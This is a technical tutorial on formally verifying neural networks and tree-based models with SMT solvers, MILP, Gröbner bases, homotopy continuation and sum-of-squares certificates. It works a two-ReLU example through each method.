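# Computer algebra and SMT solvers for verifying learned systems

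## Turning a learned system and its safety property into a formula

Formal verification of a learned system means trying to prove, rather than test, that a trained model behaves properly on every input in some region. The model is usually a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees that classifies images, issues warnings or steers machines. Once training has fixed its weights, the model is a function built from ordinary arithmetic. An engineer can therefore write the model and its safety property as formulas over the real numbers and give both to a program that searches for a proof or a refutation.

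Two families of programs can verify learned systems. Computer algebra manipulates polynomials exactly, and its proofs are identities between polynomials. The other family searches through cases, and includes SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which decide whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Both families first need the system and its safety property translated into a formula, and choices made in that translation determine much of what comes later.

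### From a property to a search for its violation

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in the form most of the field uses. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to show that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. When the property is an image classifier's robustness, X contains every image whose pixels differ by at most ε from those of a given photograph, and Y contains the score vectors in which the correct label has the highest score.

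The oldest benchmark in neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks turn five measurements of an intruder's position and motion into one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the nine properties that the system's engineers wrote: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here X is a box, with one interval per measurement, and Y is a comparison among the five output scores.

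Such a box holds infinitely many inputs, so no program can try them all. Verifiers instead work on the negation of the claim "for every x in X, f(x) is in Y", which is that some x in X has f(x) outside Y. This is a constraint-solving problem: find values for x and every intermediate quantity in the network that satisfy the network's arithmetic, the conditions for X and the negation of the conditions for Y. A solution gives a counterexample, a concrete input on which the model violates the property. If no solution exists, the property holds everywhere in X. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines verification as this existence question, with the answers SAT (a solution exists) and UNSAT (none does).

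The word "satisfiable" can be confusing at first, because it means that a counterexample exists. The annual competition for verification tools follows the same convention. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that each specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description. The network is in a separate file. Version 2.0 of the specification language, VNN-LIB, which its maintainers announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, keeps that separation. It also gives the language a precise meaning for the first time. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a function from a set of models to a truth value, which is true if some input makes all the assertions hold at once.

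An SMT solver can check a rule even where there is little data to test it on. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways towards a river bank or other free face in an earthquake. The models were trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One rule was that a site more than 2.5 km from any free face, with peak shaking below 0.35 g, should not count as high risk. Only four training sites meet both conditions, so testing on the data would check the rule at only four points. Kumar gave the model and the negated rule to the SMT solver Z3, which covers every input that meets the conditions. A standard model built with XGBoost, a library that adds up many small decision trees, was 82.5% accurate but broke this rule and the three others Kumar checked.

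One of those other rules was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. This rule compares the model's predictions for two inputs, so the formula contains two copies of the model, each with its own variables. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the copies into a single artificial network. The new version lets users declare several networks in one query and mark two of them as the same.

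For a controller, the formula must also describe the plant, the physical system that the controller steers. The controller reads the plant's state x and returns an input u = N(x), the plant moves to a new state g(x, u), and the cycle repeats. A property such as "the car always keeps a safe distance" concerns whole trajectories, so no single query about N can express it. One approach is to chain k copies of the network and the plant together, which covers only k steps. The other is to find an auxiliary function of the state, such as a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory and so proves stability, or a barrier certificate, whose sign separates reachable states from unsafe ones. The condition on such a function must hold for all states in a region but involves only one step or one instant, and its violation can again be written as a formula, which has a solution exactly when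 the condition fails.

### What an answer is worth

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Definitions vary slightly. Isac and colleagues also require a sound algorithm to be right when it reports a violation, and they use completeness to mean only that the algorithm always terminates. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement.

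Most incomplete methods get their speed from a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. If the easier problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the property is proved. If it has one, that solution may not solve the original. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) computes an upper bound L on the margin by which any wrong label can beat the correct one within the allowed perturbations. A negative L proves robustness, but a positive L is inconclusive.

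Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries. However, a complete verifier resolves more of them when the limit is longer.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof that none exists, because anyone can run the network on it. When tools in the competition disagree, the organisers use this check and side with the tool claiming a violation only if its counterexample works. A proof that no counterexample exists has no single point to test, but a tool can supply a certificate, which is evidence that another program can verify without repeating the search. Raghunathan and colleagues' bound L is a certificate in a loose sense, and an identity between polynomials is one in the strict sense.

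Complexity theory gives a reason to expect some certificates to be long. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, a proposed violation is quick to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends this result to networks with a single hidden layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem that proving no violation exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are equal, some true properties of ReLU networks therefore have no short certificate of any kind.

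### Which functions have an exact formula

Whether a method can be complete depends first on the functions inside the model. They fall into three classes.

**Piecewise linear functions.** The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore continuous, and linear on each of finitely many regions. Conversely, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that any continuous piecewise linear function of n variables can be written as a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ + 1. Decision trees are also piecewise linear, but not continuous. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, so an ensemble of trees is constant on each of finitely many boxes. Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" describe all these models exactly, and solvers for such formulas always terminate.

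**Polynomial and rational functions.** Some networks apply a power such as t² instead of ReLU. Others, like the ones in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022), have no activation function and multiply features together. In both cases each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use this to state robustness geometrically. The boundary between two labels lies on the zero set of a polynomial, and the robustness margin is the distance from the test point to that boundary. Squaring at each of ten hidden layers gives a polynomial of degree up to 1,024, so encodings usually keep a separate variable for each neuron and a low-degree equation for each layer. A quotient y = p(x)/q(x) can also be encoded with polynomials, as y·q(x) = p(x) with q(x) ≠ 0.

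Polynomial equations and inequalities over the reals are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every such question, but doing so can be computationally hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm that exact verification is ∃R-complete for any non-linear polynomial activation. This makes it as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder.

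**Transcendental functions.** Sigmoid, tanh and softplus contain the exponential function, and no finite set of polynomial conditions describes them exactly. Isac and colleagues studied networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation. They proved that an algorithm to verify all such networks exists if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether it is decidable, and the question was still open when they wrote.

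Two ways round it are in use. One is to enclose the curve in a region with polynomial edges. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, start with a single condition for y = sigmoid(x):

(y − 0.5)(0.25x + 0.5 − y) ≥ 0

At x = 2, this bound allows any y from 0.5 to 1, although the true value is about 0.88. The paper calls the bound very conservative and tightens it with a second condition of the same kind. The result is sound but no longer complete.

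The other way is to change the network. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (2025) replaces tanh(x) with y = cx/√(1 + c²x²), where c = 1.171. The polynomial equation y²(1 + c²x²) = c²x², with y and x of the same sign, describes this curve exactly. The curve only approximates tanh (0.760 against 0.762 at x = 1, but 0.920 against 0.964 at x = 2), so a proof about a network that uses it does not carry over to a tanh network already in use. The method suits controllers that have not yet been trained.

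The gap between the classes narrows when a verifier may err by a fixed tolerance ε. Finding the range of a network's output is then NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise linear activations, provided they have bounded slope, as Isac and colleagues note. *Iterated Narrow Networks* obtains NP-completeness for its own robust variant, which covers tanh. The worst obstacles therefore arise when a property holds or fails by a very small margin, though verifying one that holds by a wide margin is still hard.

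### Three ways to write a ReLU

ReLU gets special attention because it is piecewise linear and also has an exact polynomial description. The first property lets case-searching solvers handle it exactly, and the second lets us use algebraic methods. When a ReLU controller steers a plant with polynomial equations, the combined system is no longer piecewise linear, but polynomial conditions still describe it exactly. There are three standard ways to write y = ReLU(x).

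The polynomial encoding, which Raghunathan and colleagues use, has three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0

The equation forces y to be either 0 or x, and the inequalities make y the larger of the two. This encoding needs no case enumeration and no bounds on x. The product y(y − x) makes the problem hard because the points that satisfy the equation do not form a convex set.

The logical encoding spells the cases out:

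(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0)

Every piece is linear. Both cases include x = 0, which is harmless because they agree there. If the cases were x > 0 and x < 0 instead, the formula would have no solution at x = 0, so the solver would miss any counterexample there and could "prove" a false property. The drawback of this encoding is the number of case combinations, which can reach 2ⁿ for a network with n ReLUs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

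The MILP encoding needs to know beforehand that x lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Tjeng and colleagues write it with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a

When a = 1, the conditions reduce to y = x and x ≥ 0. When a = 0, they reduce to y = 0 and x ≤ 0. If the bounds show that x never changes sign on the input region, the neuron is stable, meaning that y is always x or always 0 there, and the solver doesn't need the variable a for that neuron. Loose bounds are safe but slow the search, while wrong bounds would exclude real behaviour and make the answer unsound.

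On a bounded input region all three encodings have the same solutions, but they differ when a solver relaxes them. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP conditions become linear, and with l = −1 and u = 1 they allow any y from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The polynomial encoding relaxes to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but that the semidefinite one can be tighter for several because it accounts for how the ReLUs vary together.

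### A running example

A function with two ReLUs is enough to show these differences at work:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x between −1 and 1

The claim to prove is f(x) ≤ 0.1. It holds with a margin of 0.1 because f is zero everywhere: f(x) is x − 0 − x for x ≥ 0 and 0 − (−x) − x for x ≤ 0. The example is useful because a method that bounds each of the three terms separately misses their cancellation. Katz and colleagues illustrate their solver on a similar network, which has two ReLUs and always outputs its input.

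Write p for ReLU(x) and q for ReLU(−x). A violation is then a triple (x, p, q) that satisfies one column of the table below together with

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and p − q − x ≥ 0.1

| | Polynomial | Logical | MILP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = ReLU(x) | p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p(p − x) = 0 | (x ≥ 0 and p = x) or (x ≤ 0 and p = 0) | p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ x + 1 − a, p ≤ a, a ∈ {0, 1} |
| q = ReLU(−x) | q ≥ 0, q ≥ −x, q(q + x) = 0 | (x ≤ 0 and q = −x) or (x ≥ 0 and q = 0) | q ≥ 0, q ≥ −x, q ≤ −x + 1 − b, q ≤ b, b ∈ {0, 1} |

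The negation of f ≤ 0.1 is f > 0.1. The version with f ≥ 0.1 is for MILP solvers and many polynomial methods, which accept only non-strict inequalities. If that version has no solution, then f < 0.1 throughout the input region, which is slightly stronger than the claim. The MILP bounds come from the input region, where x and −x both lie between −1 and 1.

Any sound and complete method must find that each column has no solution. The verdict is not in doubt for a system this small, but methods differ in how they reach it and in how they would handle 300 ReLUs, a tanh or an attached plant. The differences depend on which functions and properties a method can express without approximation, how much more computation it needs as the number of neurons, the number of inputs and the degree of the polynomials grow, and what its answer guarantees. The answer may be a proof about real numbers or about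 the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs, and it may or may not come with a certificate that someone else can check.

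## Exact algebra with Gröbner bases and elimination

The polynomial encoding of the running example consists of equations and inequalities. The standard exact tool for polynomial equations is the Gröbner basis, a rewritten version of the system that lets a program work out its consequences by division. Bruno Buchberger introduced Gröbner bases in 1965, along with an algorithm for computing them. When all the equations are linear, the algorithm amounts to Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another until the unknowns drop out. Buchberger's algorithm works with whole numbers and fractions and never rounds. But it cannot handle inequalities, which matter a great deal for ReLU networks.

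### Ideals, division and Buchberger's algorithm

If the polynomials f₁, …, fₛ are all zero at some point, so is any sum h₁f₁ + … + hₛfₛ with polynomial coefficients hᵢ. The set of all such sums is the ideal that the f's generate. Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024), in *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs*, compare it to a theory with the equations f₁ = 0, …, fₛ = 0 as its axioms. Showing that a polynomial g is in the ideal proves that g = 0 follows from these axioms.

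The natural test for whether h is in the ideal is to divide it and check whether the remainder is zero. With several variables, division requires an order that determines each polynomial's leading term. In the lexicographic order p > q > w > x, terms containing p rank above all terms without it. Among terms without p, those containing q rank above the rest, and so on. Division subtracts multiples of the divisors from h until no remaining term is divisible by any of the divisors' leading terms. For arbitrary divisors this test is unreliable, because the remainder can be non-zero even when h is in the ideal.

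The running example shows the problem and the cure. As before, p stands for ReLU(x) and q for ReLU(−x), and w is the value of the function. The equations are

p(p − x) = 0, q(q + x) = 0, w = p − q − x

1. Replace p with w + q + x. The first equation becomes (w + q + x)(w + q) = 0, and the second is still q² + qx = 0.
2. Both now have the leading term q². Subtracting one from the other leaves 2qw + w² + xw = 0.
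3. Multiply q² + qx by w, and 2qw + w² + xw by q/2, so that the leading terms match again. Subtracting leaves ½qwx − ½qw².
4. Divide this by the polynomial from step 2, which means replacing qw with −½(w² + xw). The remainder is ¼(w³ − x²w).

So w³ − x²w = w(w − x)(w + x) must be zero. This polynomial was in the ideal from the start, but dividing it by the earlier polynomials could not have shown that, because w³ is not a multiple of p, q² or qw.

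The combinations in steps 2 and 3, which cancel two leading terms, are called S-polynomials. Buchberger's algorithm forms one for every pair of polynomials in the current set, divides it by the set, and adds any non-zero remainder to the set. It stops when every pair's S-polynomial leaves remainder zero. Here it stops after adding w³ − x²w, and the resulting set is a Gröbner basis. Division by a Gröbner basis gives a unique remainder, which is zero exactly when the polynomial is in the ideal.

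The last polynomial contains neither p nor q, so the computation has eliminated both. The lexicographic order guarantees this in general: the basis polynomials free of p and q generate every polynomial consequence that involves only w and x. The program can also record how it got there. In this case the record is the identity

w³ − x²w = 4w(q² + qx) + (w − x − 2q)(2qw + w² + xw)

which anyone can check by multiplying out, without trusting the program.

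Computing a Gröbner basis can take a very long time. Kaufmann and Berthomieu note that the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, because the basis itself can be that large. At n = 10, 2^(2ⁿ) is above 10³⁰⁸. Most systems are far from the worst case, but the growth is visible even in small ones. In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) timed a standard routine on batches of 1,000 random systems. A batch took 4 seconds with two variables and 216 seconds with three. With five variables, more than a quarter of the runs hit a five-second limit. A routine that converts between term orders brought the five-variable batch down to 164 seconds, so the choice of order also greatly affects running time.

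### Why the equations are not enough for ReLU

The equation w(w − x)(w + x) = 0 allows w to be 0, x or −x, while the true function is always 0. The value w = x comes from p = x and q = −x. At x = 0.5, this gives q = −0.5 and w = 0.5. This point satisfies every equation and appears to violate the claim w ≤ 0.1. Only the inequality q ≥ 0 rules it out. The value w = −x comes from p = q = 0. At x = −0.5, it also gives w = 0.5, but this point violates the inequality q ≥ −x.

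Replacing the inequality with the equation q = s², where s is a new variable, does not exclude the false solution. The equation forces q ≥ 0 over the real numbers, but a Gröbner basis describes solutions over the complex numbers, where −0.5 also has a square root. Methods that can handle inequalities include sum-of-squares certificates, which multiply the inequalities into the identity, and cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides real space into regions where the signs of the polynomials are constant.

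The number of false solutions also grows with the size of the network. Each ReLU equation allows two values, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations for a single input, only one of which matches the network. For a hidden layer with typical weights, these combinations give 2ⁿ different outputs, and eliminating the neurons leaves a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ in w. The running example has four combinations, but two of them give w = 0, so the degree is 3. Elimination therefore has the same explosion of cases as the logical encoding, but combines all the cases, including the impossible ones, into one polynomial.

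Splitting by hand into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 removes the impossible cases. But every equation is then linear, so Gaussian elimination or linear programming can do anything a Gröbner basis could.

Fukasaku, Kabata and Okuno (2025), in *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization*, instead treat the weights as unknowns and look for every local minimum of the training loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They first fix which units are active on which data points, which makes the problem algebraic but still non-linear, and then apply computational algebra to each pattern separately. The method addresses training rather than verification, and the amount of computation limited them to networks with a few hidden units.

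### Why they work for arithmetic circuits

Gröbner bases are much better suited to a verification problem in chip design, proving that a circuit of logic gates multiplies two numbers. Every signal a in the circuit is 0 or 1, and these are the only solutions of a² − a = 0 over both the real and the complex numbers. The gates can also be written as equations, since an AND gate with inputs a and b outputs ab, and a NOT gate with input a outputs 1 − a. The specification is an equation too, setting the number represented by the output bits equal to the product of the two input numbers. Because the problem has no inequalities, there are no false solutions to exclude.

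A half adder, the smallest interesting case, adds two bits a and b. It outputs a carry C = ab and a sum bit S = a + b − 2ab, and it should satisfy 2C + S = a + b. Substituting for C and S in 2C + S − (a + b) gives 2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − (a + b). The remainder is zero, which proves the circuit correct for all inputs.

Verifying a circuit also avoids the slow step of computing a Gröbner basis. If the term order ranks each gate's output above its inputs, the leading term of each gate polynomial is that gate's output variable. Kaufmann and Berthomieu explain that the gate polynomials and the equations for the input bits then already form a Gröbner basis, so Buchberger's algorithm is unnecessary. Verification requires only division, which the program does by substituting gate by gate from the outputs back to the inputs.

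The polynomials can still grow very large during division. In their two-bit multiplier, the specification starts with 8 terms and has 13 after four substitutions. For 16-bit multipliers, a study they cite found intermediate results with more than a million terms. *Spectral Approach to Verifying Non-linear Arithmetic Circuits* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this growth by first locating the adders inside a multiplier and replacing each with its linear relation, as in the half adder above. Its program verified a 1,024-bit multiplier with over 12 million gates in about 2.7 hours, and one of a more compact design, with 3 million gates, in 139 seconds.

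However, it failed on some much smaller circuits whose adders had no recognisable structure. It also gave no proof either way for two 256-bit multipliers with deliberate bugs, because the bugs broke the pattern it relies on. The number of gates evidently matters less than their regularity. Trained weights have no comparable regularity, and a robustness claim is an inequality rather than an equation.

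### Robustness as a distance

Networks with polynomial activations at least remove the inequalities inside the neurons. Alexandr and colleagues deal with the remaining one, the robustness claim itself, by computing the distance from a test point x₀ to the decision boundary. Let g(x) be the score of the label that the network gives x₀ minus the score of a rival label, so that the boundary between the two is where g = 0. At the nearest boundary point, the line back to x₀ is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is parallel to the gradient ∇g. This gives the critical-point equations

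x − x₀ + λ∇g(x) = 0, g(x) = 0

With n inputs, these are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of x and the number λ. They usually have finitely many solutions, and the nearest boundary point is among them. When there are finitely many, a program can handle inequalities by testing each solution. It discards the solutions that are not real, finds the smallest distance among the rest, and repeats this for each rival label.

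Suppose g(x, y) = x² + y² − 1, so the boundary is a circle, and x₀ = (2, 0). The solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at distances 1 and 3. The network is therefore robust at x₀ to any perturbation shorter than 1.

With three or more labels, a point where two scores are equal is on the real boundary only if no other label scores higher there. Alexandr and colleagues prove that one can ignore this condition and still get the correct distance from x₀ to the boundary by taking the smallest distance over all rival labels. If a third label scored higher at the nearest candidate point, its score would have equalled the original label's at a closer point on the straight line from x₀. Their distance is Euclidean, so the result does not directly apply to image classification problems where every pixel may change by up to ε.

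### Counting the candidates

The Euclidean distance (ED) degree of the boundary is the number of complex solutions the critical-point equations have for a typical test point. It is 2 for a circle, 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse or a hyperbola. Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree to measure how hard a network is to verify, and derive formulas for it when the network's weights are typical ("generic").

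For one hidden layer with activation tᵈ, let m be the number of inputs or the width of the layer, whichever is smaller. The ED degree is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹]

With squares (d = 2) this is just 2m. With cubes it is 3(2ᵐ − 1), so 45 for m = 4.

For s hidden layers that are all at least as wide as the input, the network has degree D = dˢ and the ED degree is

D · [1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹]

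A network with two hidden layers of squaring units has degree D = 4. With 10 inputs, the formula gives 4 × (3¹⁰ − 1)/2 = 118,096 points, which is a lot of work for one test point but conceivable. A 784-pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, gives about 2 × 10³⁷⁴ points, too many for any computer. With a single wide layer of squaring units, the same image gives only 1,568 points, and a rotation of the coordinates reduces the system to one equation for λ of degree 1,568, which a computer can solve.

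Narrow layers lower the count, though no general formula is known for them. The table compares the ED degrees that Alexandr and colleagues computed for small networks with the values the formula for wide layers would give.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation | Degree D | ED degree | Wide-layer formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3, 2 | t² | 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | t³ | 9 | 333 | 657 |
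| 3 | 2, 3 | t³ | 9 | 81 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | t² | 4 | 128 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | t² | 4 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | t² | 4 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | t² | 8 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | t² | 8 | 328 | 456 |

A cubic network with three inputs and five hidden neurons already has 333 candidate points. Swapping its two hidden layers cuts this to 81, because a first layer of width 2 passes on only two combinations of the inputs. The problem is then effectively two-dimensional, and the formula with n = 2 gives 9 × (1 + 8) = 81.

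The same group also counted critical points for "lightning" self-attention, a version of the attention layer in language models that is polynomial because it omits the softmax function. The input is a short sequence of tokens, each represented by a few numbers, and the two output scores are cubic polynomials in all N of these numbers. A generic cubic in N variables has ED degree 3(2ᴺ − 1), which is 3,069 for N = 10. The counts for the attention layers ranged from 7 to 1,155. They depended in part on how the ten numbers were divided, with at most 117 for five tokens of two numbers each and up to 1,155 for two tokens of five. The structure of attention clearly reduces the count, but a single token in a real language model has thousands of numbers, and real models use softmax, which is not polynomial.

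Most of these points are also useless for verification because they are not real. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real critical points grows at most like dⁿᐟ² as the activation degree d increases, compared with dⁿ for the complex ones. But their solver has to find the complex points to determine which are real.

### How exact is "exact"?

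Alexandr and colleagues call their procedure exact certification. It does not use Gröbner bases to find the critical points, which would be too slow, but homotopy continuation. This method starts from a different system G whose solutions are known and deforms it gradually into the target system F:

γ(1 − t)G + tF = 0, with t going from 0 to 1

As t increases in small steps, the program follows each solution of G along its path. At each step it estimates the next point by extrapolating along the tangent, then corrects the estimate with Newton's method. The paths that reach t = 1 end at solutions of F.

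The constant γ is a random complex number that keeps paths from colliding. For example, if G = x² − 1 and F = x² + 1, setting γ = 1 gives x² = 1 − 2t, and the two paths meet at x = 0 when t = ½, where Newton's method breaks down. For other values of γ, the paths meet only if γ(1 − t) = t, which is impossible when γ is not real. In general, a random γ avoids such collisions with probability one.

That guarantee applies to the true paths, but the program follows them in floating-point arithmetic with finite steps. If two paths come close, it can jump from one to the other, finding one solution twice and missing another. Guillemot and Lairez (2024), in *Validated Numerics for Algebraic Path Tracking*, say that correct tracking is not guaranteed by the leading packages, including HomotopyContinuation.jl, which Alexandr and colleagues use.

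Losing a solution is dangerous for verification because, if it is the nearest boundary point, the computed margin is too large and the program certifies a network that is not robust. Checking that each reported point solves the equations can't detect a missing point. In the self-attention experiments, the obvious approach would follow as many paths as a generic cubic has solutions. Most of them run off to infinity, and Alexandr and colleagues warn that the resulting instability makes the solver drop valid solutions. They switched to a search that starts from one known solution and stops when a heuristic indicates that the list is complete, so strictly speaking their attention counts are lower bounds.

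They also tested the verifier on 160 eight-input cases, 80 of which contained a planted counterexample. It correctly rejected all 80, taking under 0.1 seconds per case for networks of squares and 4 to 6 seconds for cubes. This is encouraging but a fairly weak test of completeness, because the verifier needs only one boundary point inside the allowed radius to reject a case, even if the solver has lost others.

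An upper bound on the number of solutions can sometimes show that the solver has found them all. A network with eight inputs and one hidden layer of ten squaring units has at most 16 critical points when their number is finite. If the solver finds 16 and a separate check proves that they are distinct and genuine, none is missing. The bound is less useful for the cubic network in the table, where the solver found 333 solutions and the bound is 657. There could be no others, or the solver could have missed some.

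The more general remedy is to certify the tracking itself. *Certified numerical homotopy tracking* (2009) presented the first implementation that did not rely on heuristics. Guillemot and Lairez made certified tracking much faster with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values. Their algorithm encloses the current solution in a box and proves that the box contains exactly one solution. *Belyi map verification using certified path tracking* (2026) describes Algpath, a program that implements the algorithm. In each round, Algpath refines the box and then advances t only as far as the proof still holds for every value in between, so it cannot jump to another path. With a good extrapolation rule, it takes the same order of magnitude of steps as uncertified software. I see no obstacle in principle to using such a tracker for robustness, although it covers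 only paths whose solutions stay isolated and finite, and paths that go to infinity would need separate treatment.

Even with perfect tracking, the critical-point equations can miss the nearest boundary point, because they assume that the gradient of g is not zero there. Let g = y² − x³, which a network can compute with one hidden layer of three units that cube their inputs. The boundary point nearest to x₀ = (−1, 0) is the origin, at distance 1, where the boundary has a sharp tip. The gradient vanishes there, so no λ satisfies the equations, and they have no real solution elsewhere. The published procedure starts with an infinite margin and lowers it for each real solution it finds, so it would certify this network at x₀ for every radius. Generic weights don't produce such tips. For a particular network, one can rule them out by using a Gröbner basis to show that g and its gradient have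 no common zero.

### Learning to compute Gröbner bases

Because Gröbner bases take so much computation, Kera and colleagues trained transformers to output them directly. They generated training data backwards, by choosing a random basis and scrambling it into an ordinary system with the same ideal. For systems with rational coefficients and two to five variables, the best models output entirely correct bases 87% to 94% of the time. With arithmetic modulo 31, they did so 29% to 51% of the time. The systems with more variables were also sparser, so the steady accuracy does not show that the problem stops getting harder as variables are added.

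Many wrong answers had the right terms and only a few wrong coefficients, so they can still serve as hints to a conventional algorithm. But an answer can't serve as a proof until it has been checked, and the routine tests are not enough. Given a system F and a proposed basis G, these tests confirm that all S-polynomials of G and all polynomials in F leave remainder zero when divided by G. The basis {1} passes both tests for any F, but it implies that F has no solutions, so a verifier that accepted it would declare every network safe.

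We still need a proof that every polynomial in G follows from F. The usual way to get one is to compute a Gröbner basis of F, which the transformer was supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, the model could also output the multipliers, as in the identity for w³ − x²w above, so that a simple program can expand each identity and compare its two sides.

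## Sum-of-squares certificates for networks

Unlike a Gröbner basis, a sum-of-squares (SOS) certificate can use the inequalities q ≥ 0 and q ≥ −x, which rule out the false solutions of the running example. It is also an identity between polynomials, but some of its terms are squares, which are never negative over the real numbers, and others contain the inequalities.

### Bringing inequalities into the algebra

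Suppose that the polynomials g₁, …, gₘ are nonnegative at some point and h₁, …, hᵣ are zero there. A sum of squares is also nonnegative at that point, and multiplying it by any of the g's keeps it nonnegative. Multiples of the h's are zero. The constraints therefore have no common solution if someone can find an identity

−1 = s₀ + Σ sᵢgᵢ + Σ sᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ + … + Σ tⱼhⱼ

where each s is a sum of squares and each t can be any polynomial. At a common solution the right-hand side would be nonnegative, which contradicts the −1 on the left. The converse is also true, and is known as the Positivstellensatz. It goes back to work by Jean-Louis Krivine in 1964 and Gilbert Stengle in 1974. If the constraints have no common real solution, such an identity always exists, although it may be extremely long.

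The running example has a short certificate. As before, p stands for ReLU(x), q for ReLU(−x) and w for p − q − x. Let d = p − x and e = q + x. The polynomial encoding then requires p, q, d and e to be nonnegative, with pd = 0 and qe = 0.

1. From the definition of d, w = d − q. From the definition of e, w = p − e.
2. Multiplying these two expressions gives w² = (d − q)(p − e) = pd − de − pq + qe.
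3. Since pd and qe are zero, w² = −(de + pq).

The right-hand side of step 3 cannot be positive and a square cannot be negative, so w = 0. The claim to prove was w ≤ 0.1, and its certificate is

0.1 − w = 2.5(w − 0.2)² + 2.5(de + pq)

We can check it by expanding the square, which gives 2.5w² − w + 0.1. By step 3, the last term equals −2.5w², so the two w² terms cancel and leave 0.1 − w. Every term on the right is nonnegative, so w is at most 0.1.

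The same facts give an identity of the Positivstellensatz form. A violation would satisfy w − 0.1 ≥ 0, but

−1 = 100(w − 0.1)² + 20(w − 0.1) + 100(de + pq) − 100pd − 100qe

This holds for all real x, p and q, and a reader can confirm it in a few lines without trusting any solver. The proof does not split into the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. It also doesn't use the bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the claim holds for every real x.

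### How a program finds the squares

For larger problems, a program fixes a maximum degree and leaves the coefficients of the multipliers as unknowns. To require that a polynomial F of degree 2k is a sum of squares, it uses the vector z of all monomials up to degree k. Any such F equals zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q, called a Gram matrix. F is a sum of squares exactly when some choice of Q has no negative eigenvalues, and factoring that Q gives the squares. Matching the coefficients of F and zᵀQz gives linear equations in the entries of Q. These equations and the eigenvalue condition form a semidefinite program (SDP), which standard solvers can handle.

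This explains the 2.5 in the running example. We want a λ ≥ 0 for which 0.1 − w − λ(de + pq) is a sum of squares. By step 3, this polynomial equals λw² − w + 0.1. With z = (1, w), its Gram matrix has rows (0.1, −0.5) and (−0.5, λ). Because the diagonal entries are nonnegative, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when its determinant is nonnegative, which means 0.1λ ≥ 0.25. The smallest possible λ is therefore 2.5, where the determinant is zero and one square is enough.

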